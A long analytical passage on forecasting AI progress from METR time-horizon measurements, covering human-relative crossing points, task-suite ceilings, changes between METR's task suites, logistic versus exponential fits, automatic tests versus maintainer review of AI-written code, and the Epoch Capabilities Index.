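Here a is the logarithm of the AI's odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much that logarithm falls each time the task length doubles. The subscript H marks the same quantities for people. GPT-5 had a higher a than people (4.1 compared with 2.55) but also a higher b (0.58 compared with 0.39), and the curves crossed at a task length of about four and a half hours.

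This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period. If both trends continued, AI would reach one month of work about four years sooner on the human-relative measure than on METR's.

The faster growth comes largely from the denominator, b − b_H, which approaches zero as the AI's rate of decline approaches the human rate. As it does, the crossing point grows towards infinity. This happened with Opus 4.5, whose curve was almost exactly as steep as the human one.

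Such a sensitive measure needs good human data, but METR didn't intend its human success rates for this purpose. Ho notes that baseliners sometimes failed because they lacked the right expertise, were interrupted or got bored. The payment scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

Assuming better-motivated baseliners cut Opus 4.5's crossing point to 35.9 minutes, but had much less effect on the forecast date for AI to overtake people at every task length, which moved from about the middle of 2026 to the end of that year. The small shift offers limited reassurance because the forecast assumed a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.

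### When a threshold changes the slope

If β is the same for old and new models, changing from one fixed threshold to another shifts the trend but doesn't change its slope. Most of the evidence supports this. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects the same at higher thresholds. Hamilton found that newer models had lower hazards overall but no consistent change in κ, and a common slope predicted hidden results best.

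Comparisons between individual models can still show the two horizons growing at different rates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came out about a year apart, the 50% horizon grew from 59 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.3 months. The 80% horizon grew from about 15 minutes to 70, doubling every 5.4 months. To reach 167 hours, the 80% horizon would have to double about seven more times, which would take 39 months at that rate or 29 months at four months per doubling.

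Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes are enough to explain the difference. If those failures are counted as passes, the 50% horizon doubles every 3.8 months over the same period and the 80% horizon about every 4 months. The comparison is rough, because the 15-minute figure comes from METR's older suite and Barry changed the results of only one model. It still suggests that forecasters should take the doubling time from the 50% trend and treat the 80% threshold as a delay of roughly nine to 13 months.

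The same approach works for a requirement of four successes in a row if the ratio of 2.3 to 2.4 holds for future models. At 99%, the slope may well be the same, but the delay could be two and a half to four years, depending on the curve. Forecasters can't convert the human-AI crossing point into a 50% forecast by adding a fixed number of months, because its threshold falls as tasks get longer and its growth rate depends on how the AI's curve changes shape.

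## What happened when models outgrew METR's task suite

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by late 2025 it was running short of them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that people could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. METR doubled the number of longer tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A suite with much longer tasks followed in November.

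METR's ceiling could make forecasts too late by hiding progress, or too early, depending on how forecasters handled the unreliable readings.

### Why the readings became erratic

On a benchmark scored in percent, the best models cluster just below the maximum and the trend flattens. Time horizons have no such ceiling because METR can extend a model's fitted curve beyond the longest task. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. As models get close to passing every task, their estimated horizons therefore become erratic and can be too long or too short.

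Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. If all 31 took exactly 16 hours, and success fell with task length as steeply as it does for Claude Opus 4.6 (a β of about 0.6), a model with a 12-hour horizon would pass about 14 of them and a model with a 24-hour horizon about 17. But a model tends to either pass a given task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt, so the luck of which tasks METR included could easily change the count by three, as much as doubling the horizon would.

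This helps explain why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a forecast of when AI will reach 2,000 hours would shift by about 16 months depending on which end was right. Cotra warned in March 2026 that the suite could hardly distinguish ability levels in this range.

The result also depends heavily on a few tasks. Leaving out public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 40%, to roughly seven hours, which would delay a forecast by about three months. The model may have memorised some public solutions, and it does unusually well on the public RE-Bench problems.

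METR posted its 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 by then. METR says it has limited capacity and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Forecasters therefore had few measurements of the newest models, and the highest measurements were unreliable.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. At the same hourly rate, two baselines for each of fifty 2,000-hour tasks would cost over $60 million and take 200,000 hours of expert work. If horizons double every four months, the longest tasks must become eight times longer each year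 to keep up.

### What forecasters can do with readings above the limit

Suppose horizons double every four months, and five successive models reach 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. A forecaster who can't trust readings above 16 hours might record the last two as 16. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the recorded figures gives a doubling time of eight months, twice the true value. It also puts the date when models reach 2,000 hours about two years and nine months too late.

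A better statistical method treats the last two readings as lower bounds, allowing any value of 16 hours or more. This avoids the false plateau, but the slope then depends mostly on older models. If progress had recently sped up, the forecaster would see little sign of it and still give a late date.

Dropping the high readings can also bias the slope, though it seems more neutral. If two new models both have a true horizon of 14 hours, but measurement error makes one read 10 hours and the other 20, dropping only the 20-hour reading makes the new models look weaker than they are. The trend is then too shallow and the forecast date too late. The forecaster could instead drop every model released after a certain date. This removes the bias but discards some good readings and misses any recent change in the trend.

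The last option is to keep the high readings and allow for their wide margins of error. METR fits its standard trend line as if each horizon were exact. If a forecaster weights the horizons by their precision, Opus 4.6 counts for about a third as much as Opus 4.5. But weighting can't fix an error that pushes all the newest readings in one direction. Alexander Barry's correction for noise in task lengths, described earlier, suggests METR's horizons for the strongest models are too long. If so, keeping those readings would make the trend too steep and the predicted dates too early.

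### How new tasks changed the trend without any change in the models

METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 when it moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, including 26 whose estimated human time changed. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In TH1, the horizon doubled 4.7 times in the 29 months from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5. TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes 5.9 doublings over the same period.

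New tasks can have this effect because tasks that take people the same time may not be equally hard for AI. Suppose a strong model passes half of a suite's four-hour tasks. METR then adds an equal number of four-hour tasks that suit AI better, and the model passes 70% of them. Its success rate at four hours is now 60%, so its 50% horizon must be longer than four hours. A weak model fails all the four-hour tasks, so its horizon barely changes. If METR also adds short tasks that are unusually hard for AI, the weak model's horizon falls. Both additions make the trend steeper.

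METR had also switched the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran some models with both programs to find out whether the switch affected the results.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria (minutes) | Old tasks, Inspect (minutes) | New tasks, Vivaria (minutes) | New tasks, Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
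| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the choice of software made almost no difference. With both suites run in Inspect, the new tasks raised o3's horizon by about half, hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. The tasks therefore seem to explain most of the steeper trend. Some of the difference may come from which models were included, since METR remeasured only 14 of the original 33.

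METR noted that the new doubling time was within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but only just. That interval also allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but about two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. With so much overlap, a drop from 165 to 131 days is more surprising than the interval suggests. METR acknowledged that it had expanded the suite without rigid rules for choosing tasks.

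None of this shows that the old trend was right. METR had fixed or removed faulty tasks, and the added long tasks made the estimates for the newest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a forecaster who compared a new model's TH1.1 horizon with an older model's TH1 horizon could mistake the effect of different tasks for a change in AI capabilities.

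### The argument that growth had already begun to slow

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the exponential trend itself. They took METR's TH1 horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve:

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h(d) is the horizon at release date d, γ is the ceiling, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the last, fell on 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that a plateau was also plausible, not to offer a firm forecast.

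A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's horizons around the inflection point were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. If that were correct, AI would never reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a full working day.

On its results page, METR responds to logistic fits in general by pointing out that the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The same problem makes the ceiling of a percentage benchmark hard to estimate from early scores. But METR is assuming that the data cover only the left side of the curve, and Ge and colleagues argue that the data already extend past the middle.

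The disagreement depends largely on how each side measures errors. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the most recent models nearly all the influence. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon adds about 190 to the total squared error. Estimating GPT-4's horizon at half a minute instead of 5.4 minutes adds only about 24, though the estimate is off by a factor of more than ten. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so the GPT-4 error counts far more than the GPT-5 error.

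Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They accept that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted the two curves in different ways. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. A logarithmic scale is more appropriate for a forecast that counts doublings, because a fit in minutes mostly ignores several years of growth.

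Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, in which a model's horizon depends on its basic language ability and on its training to reason through problems:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The functions b and r are logistic curves for basic ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep overall growth fast after basic ability levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing until the last one flattens. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

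When the paper appeared, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. This was well above the ceiling implied by the simple logistic curve, although the confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. The result for Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence against the curve, since even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Barry's corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes was also above it.

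The two-part model is harder to rule out. Its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential trend until July 2026 and then levels off. On that trend, horizons would double every seven months from GPT-5's and reach only about seven hours by July, less than METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. The horizons METR reported in November show no plateau either. However, Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only without new breakthroughs, so they could attribute the continued growth to one. *Position*, the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the original argument and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

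The ceiling of METR's suite did not cause the apparent slowdown, because all the time horizons Ge and colleagues used were under three hours and the suite still had plenty of harder tasks for those models.

### What the longer suite showed

Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the suite includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

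That rate is tenfold growth per year, the same figure *METR Time Horizons* gave in January. The longer suite therefore didn't reveal a sudden acceleration that TH1.1 had missed.

To estimate how much the old ceiling would have delayed a forecast, suppose a forecaster in May 2026 started from the 16-hour limit and used TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early November 2028. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives late July 2028, a little over three months sooner. The entire difference comes from the faster doubling time. With 131 days in both calculations, the new starting point would make the date about three weeks later.

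The new results also fit the view that TH1.1 overstated Opus 4.6's time horizon. GPT-6 Astra came out at most nine and a half months after Opus 4.6. If time horizons grew from 12 hours to 40 in that period, the doubling time was five and a half months or less, but if they grew from Barry's corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, it was four months or less. The corrected figure fits a doubling time of 3.6 months better, unless GPT-6 Astra came out well before METR's report. The comparison is rough because it combines results from two suites.

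Some forecasters had filled the gap in METR's data by converting scores on Epoch AI's composite index into time horizons. Naam cites one such conversion, which put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is five to ten times as long as its 80% horizon, depending on how METR fits the curve. At those ratios, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 140 to 275 hours, well above the working week that METR reported in November. A forecast based on the converted figure would be six and a half to ten months too early, assuming 3.6 months per doubling. In this case, the conversion could have caused a larger error than the ceiling it was meant to avoid.

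TH2's doubling time will also have some error. ErnestScribbler found that changing the treatment of human completion times moved METR's doubling time by less than 10%. If the same holds for TH2, its doubling time is between about 3.2 and 4 months, which would move the 2,000-hour date by about two months in either direction. That range doesn't cover a change in the kinds of task, which accounted for most of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1, or the possibility that researchers have consistently misjudged how long the longest tasks take people.

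### Do human graders hide superhuman progress?

A broader argument for late forecasts is that people write the answer keys and grade the work. Once AI surpasses them, they may mark its best answers wrong, and measured progress will stop near the human level. Errors in answer keys can hide progress, as the section on benchmark ceilings showed, but that doesn't settle whether the same thing happens when AI produces work that no person has done before.

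Mathematics is a useful test because a computer can check a formal proof step by step without being given the answer. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they can do this without solving it.

Suppose a benchmark asks for the fewest steps needed to carry out some calculation, and its answer key is based on the best method people have found. If an AI system finds a method with fewer steps, its answer won't match the key and will be marked wrong. But if the system also writes a formal proof that its method works, a proof checker can confirm the result even though no person had found it before.

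So superhuman work can go unnoticed when it is graded against human answer keys, and removing the keys can reveal it. But this explains little about METR's ceiling, because METR grades its tasks with code, which still passes a solution that is better than any human's. This grading does lose some information, since a program that just meets the pass mark and one that runs twice as fast both count as a single pass. The main problem with TH1.1, however, was its shortage of long tasks, and graders who recognised better work would not have fixed that.

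Mathematical breakthroughs are also difficult to place on a time horizon trend. A computer-checked proof needs no answer key, but a problem nobody had solved before has no human completion time to use as a baseline. A single success doesn't give a success rate either, because that requires knowing how often AI systems had tried similar problems and failed.

METR's method may still understate what AI companies can achieve with enough computing power. METR normally gives a model six independent runs at each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process, so its horizons are weak evidence of what thousands of agents can do together. A forecast based on these horizons could therefore give too late a date for AI solving major open problems, even if the horizons accurately describe a single agent's work.

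The argument is weakest for work that neither a computer nor an answer key can check, such as choosing a research direction. Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI has made similar hidden progress in such work, because a program can reward correct proofs during training much more easily than good judgement. Human graders might miss some excellent ideas, but METR's staff have rated newer models' evaluation designs more highly than those from models a year ago, so they can recognise at least some improvement.

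## Passing the tests and doing the job: automatic grading against human review

Most of the scores behind trend-based forecasts record whether an AI system's work passes automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be badly written, undocumented or hard to maintain, so a software project might not accept it. METR has run two studies that used both automatic tests and human review to grade the same AI-written code. In both, far less of the code was accepted by the reviewers than passed the tests.

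### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, the developers who decide which code changes to accept, had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the original developers' tests.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. Its 59-minute time horizon would predict a success rate of about 43% on tasks of this length, so the tasks were not unusually hard compared with those in METR's own suite.

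METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one did not correctly implement the main feature.

The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing attempts, about a third as long as the original developers had spent on a task. A merge rate of zero therefore understates how useful the code was. The sample is also tiny. If half of all test-passing attempts were fit to merge, four rejections in a row would happen about 6% of the time. Both projects have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a simple agent that got no feedback on its work.

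### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR (2026) published a larger study in March, this time with real maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and were much smaller than the earlier study's. The original human patches for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

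METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the tests had missed that the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

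The faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches did not work properly. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches worked and were just poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

METR also converted both sets of grades into 50% time horizons.

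| Model | Horizon according to tests (minutes) | Horizon according to maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

METR estimated that automatic grading overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months at four months per doubling. The factor is imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, which leaves little data for fitting a curve. If maintainers reject around half of all passing patches regardless of task length, the merge rate will be close to 50% even on very short tasks, and a small change in that rate will greatly change the estimated horizon.

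METR does not conclude from these results that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults.

### Why a growing gap would matter more than a large one

Suppose tests overstate the horizon by a factor g today. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do work of length H to a reviewer's satisfaction can adapt the formula from the first section:

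T = t0 + D_r · log2(gH/h0)

Here h0 is the horizon according to tests, and D_r is the doubling time of the horizon according to reviewers. If the gap is constant, D_r equals the doubling time on tests, D. If the gap itself grows by c doublings a month, then:

1/D_r = 1/D − c

The test-based trend overstates growth in the horizon for acceptable work if the gap is widening and understates it if the gap is closing (a negative c). The table assumes an initial sevenfold gap and a test-based horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, reaching 2,000 hours in 28 months.

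| Gap between tests and reviewers | Doubling time according to reviewers | Time until reviewers' horizon is 2,000 hours | Delay compared with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at sevenfold | 4 months | 39 months | 11 months |
| Doubles every year | 6 months | 59 months | 31 months |
| Halves every year | 3 months | 29 months | 1 month |

A forecaster who corrected for a constant gap would therefore predict a date 20 months too early if the gap was doubling every year, and 10 months too late if it was halving.

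The merge study gives only weak evidence about which of these is happening. Overall, merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the result depends on which models and projects are included.

| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Growth in the gap (points per year) | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
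| scikit-learn project | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx project | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest project | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

METR's time-horizon estimate is even less certain. The doubling time was 9.8 months shorter when measured by tests than by maintainer review, with a confidence interval from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. METR considered the difference too noisy to support a conclusion about the trend.

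The gap in percentage points can also widen even if newer models' passing patches are just as acceptable as older models'. Judging by the number of passing patches from each model, test scores in METR's sample rose by about 28 points a year, and adjusted merge rates averaged about 57% of test scores. If that proportion had stayed fixed, the gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed.

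A fixed proportion would still be a problem for forecasts of merge rates above 57%, because the adjusted rate could not exceed that even if a model passed every test. A forecast of when AI will reach an 80% merge rate therefore depends on how quickly the proportion improves, which test scores don't measure.

### The training argument

In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa gave a reason to expect tests to overstate models' ability. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. Benchmarks therefore tend to resemble work that models have practised, even if no company has trained on the benchmark itself. To avoid overstating real-world performance, evaluators would have to build tasks more realistic than those companies use in training, which Kwa considers hard.

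This argument gives reason to expect a gap, but the gap could grow or shrink. It would grow if companies did more and more training on automatically graded tasks and the resulting skills carried over poorly to other work. It would shrink if AI models became good enough at judging documentation and code quality for companies to use their grades as training rewards, a possibility METR raised in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains in code quality show that models can improve in ways SWE-bench's tests do not measure.

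In its June progress report, METR (2026) described the pattern Kwa would expect among agents working inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as in reimplementing a program or making it run faster, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do. Training is one possible explanation, but tasks that need these skills may also be harder for AI for other reasons.

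The messiness ratings by Kwa and colleagues, described earlier, suggest a gap of constant size, because success on short tasks rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the cleaner ones. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, instead emphasises that no model exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Given the 40-point rise on short tasks, those low scores must come mainly from longer ones.

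Equal gains in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal progress, though. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. The analysis also compares different tasks, all graded by a program, so it could not have detected cases where a model passed a messy task with code nobody would want to maintain.

Kwa's note mentions another puzzling result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. Price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs, so on METR's assumptions more expensive jobs ought to be harder for models. Kwa did not know why they weren't. Prices may also depend on urgency or on how much a client can afford, which would make them a poor measure of the hours needed.

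If the time a task takes a human has no effect on a model's success in this kind of work, the steepness β is close to zero and a time horizon has no useful meaning. A model would succeed about as often on a week-long job as on an hour-long one, so extrapolating the horizon would not predict when either would be automated.

### Tasks that need judgment

The November 2026 evaluations by Kinniment and colleagues included work that tests cannot grade, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being one its researchers would use.

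That is clear progress in a year, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the evaluations, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster can therefore say that AI is behind on this work, but not by how many months.

Models also fell short of people on METR's other judgment task, scoring philosophical arguments. The task probably comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset built by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR (2026) had used LMCA in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, LMCA was created because models are typically worse at questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, and many questions about the risks of advanced AI are of this kind.

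According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against positions in subjects such as philosophy and decision theory. Experts rated each argument's strength, correctness and other qualities, then gave it an overall rating. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts need to agree only on how good each argument is, not on whether the position it opposes is true.

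Evidence from ordinary work also shows a gap. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) covers figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks is about three hours, it is roughly one-thirteenth of the working week that METR's longer suite implied for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of about 13 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Grading may explain little of that gap. If OpenAI measures its tasks in its own researchers' hours, the whole gap could arise because people who know the code work faster than METR's contractors.

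The comparison by Naam described earlier, which found a widening gap, has the same problem with hours.

### Are human reviewers a better standard?

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The maintainers in the merge study rejected 32% of the human patches, even though their projects had already accepted all of them. Without METR's adjustment, the grader ceiling would be about 68%, and a forecaster who ignored that ceiling would predict dates that are too late.

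Some of these rejections may have causes other than inconsistency. Standards may have changed since the projects accepted the patches, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most disagreements were about finishing touches.

METR tested whether maintainers' fussiness explained the low scores of AI patches by using a looser standard, which counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way there. The models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, and the gap grew at nearly the same rate. METR also found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed more patches for the same problem.

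The adjustment itself may be too generous to AI. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept a share a of bad patches, and r is the observed merge rate, the true share of good patches is:

m = (r − a)/(0.68 − a)

With r at 34%, m is 50% if maintainers never accept bad patches, but 41% if they accept one in ten. Maintainers may also have approved some of the old human patches because they recognised them, in which case the true baseline is below 68% and the models' scores should be higher.

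Tests can also underrate AI, because some reject working solutions, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It had maintainers review 31 of these patches, which covered 27 problems. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only one problem, and correcting for this barely changed the results. However, the sample was small and not random.

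Philosophical arguments are harder to grade consistently than code. To measure disagreement on the LMCA benchmark, four to six people independently rated about 50 of its arguments. The best achievable score, estimated from their ratings, is about 85. More than half of the arguments have only one expert rating, so a single person's view often decides what counts as correct. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, and could score below a typical expert.

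There is much less evidence on whether reviewers fail to recognise good but unfamiliar code. METR did not follow the patches after review in either study to see whether the rejected ones would have caused trouble. It considered whether human standards for documentation and style might matter less when AI writes and maintains the code, because AI systems have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory than humans. It thought this somewhat unlikely, since good documentation and tests become more useful as a project grows.

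Those standards may also change as AI writes more of the code, and METR lists this as a limitation of using merge decisions as a measure. If maintainers become more tolerant of AI-written code, merge rates will rise faster than the code's quality, and forecasts of when AI will meet today's standard will be too early. If the volume of AI patches makes maintainers stricter, the same forecasts will be too late.

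## Benchmark indices built from gradable tasks

A composite capability index is a natural check on METR's trend, because its dozens of benchmarks are unlikely to share the faults of METR's task suite. But nearly all of these benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade. If AI has improved faster on such tasks than on other work, adding more benchmarks of this kind won't reveal the difference.

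The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which METR used in November 2026 to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

### How the index combines benchmarks

An early model and a recent one seldom have a useful test in common, because anything the first could attempt is trivial for the second. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score follows the formula:

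score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. σ is the same S-shaped function as before, so a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The index doesn't use human completion times, so it avoids METR's problems with timing data.

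The formula fits equally well if every ability and difficulty goes up by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose two models with those abilities take two benchmarks and get these invented scores:

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
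| A | 130 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 150 | 90% | 50% |

Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so the benchmark's difficulty is 130. Model B's odds of success there are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Dividing by the 20 points between the models gives a slope of 0.11. The same steps give the hard benchmark a difficulty of 150 and the same slope. If a new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 75%, its log-odds are 1.1. Dividing by the slope puts the model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 160. The formula predicts a score of 96% for it on the easy benchmark.

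Real scores are never this consistent, so the software finds the values that best fit all of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. It also compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of ability.

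Forecasters usually convert index scores into time horizons to make their forecasts easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores had risen linearly, at a rate equivalent to the horizon doubling about every four months. Extending that line to October 2028 and applying their conversion formula gives a horizon of about 1,900 hours, close to a working year.

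### What the entry rules leave out

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Each must produce a score between 0 and 1. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either extreme give little information about its ability. Each benchmark must also have been run on some of the same models as other benchmarks, so that Epoch can compare their difficulty.

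None of these rules requires automatic grading, but together they strongly favour it. Few organisations can afford to have experts grade the work of dozens of models and then repeat the exercise for every new release. The index therefore largely leaves out:

- work that people judge by comparing two outputs, such as the web pages on the WebDev Arena leaderboard, which ranks models without giving them a score between 0 and 1;
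- work that an expert has to review piece by piece, such as deciding whether code is fit to merge or whether a research proposal is worth pursuing;
- projects that take weeks, which cost too much to run on many models;
- jobs with no agreed test. In its July 2025 study of different fields, METR pointed out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it examined hardly covered their main skills.

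As with time horizons, a constant lag on the hard-to-grade work that the index leaves out shifts forecast dates by a fixed amount, while a growing lag also makes the slope wrong. Suppose AI gained 8 points a year on all kinds of work until 2024, then 15 a year on gradable tasks and still 8 on the rest. An index of gradable tasks would show the rate of progress almost doubling, while one that weighted both kinds of work equally would show it rising by 44%. A forecaster using the first index would expect a 30-point gain to take two years, but on the hard-to-grade work it would take three years and nine months.

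The slope can also change because the mix of benchmarks changes. As old benchmarks saturate, new ones replace them in distinguishing the best models. If the old ones mainly test general knowledge and the new ones mainly test mathematics and programming, the index measures a narrower skill in later years. The essay *General capability* makes the related criticism that people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. It also compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions.

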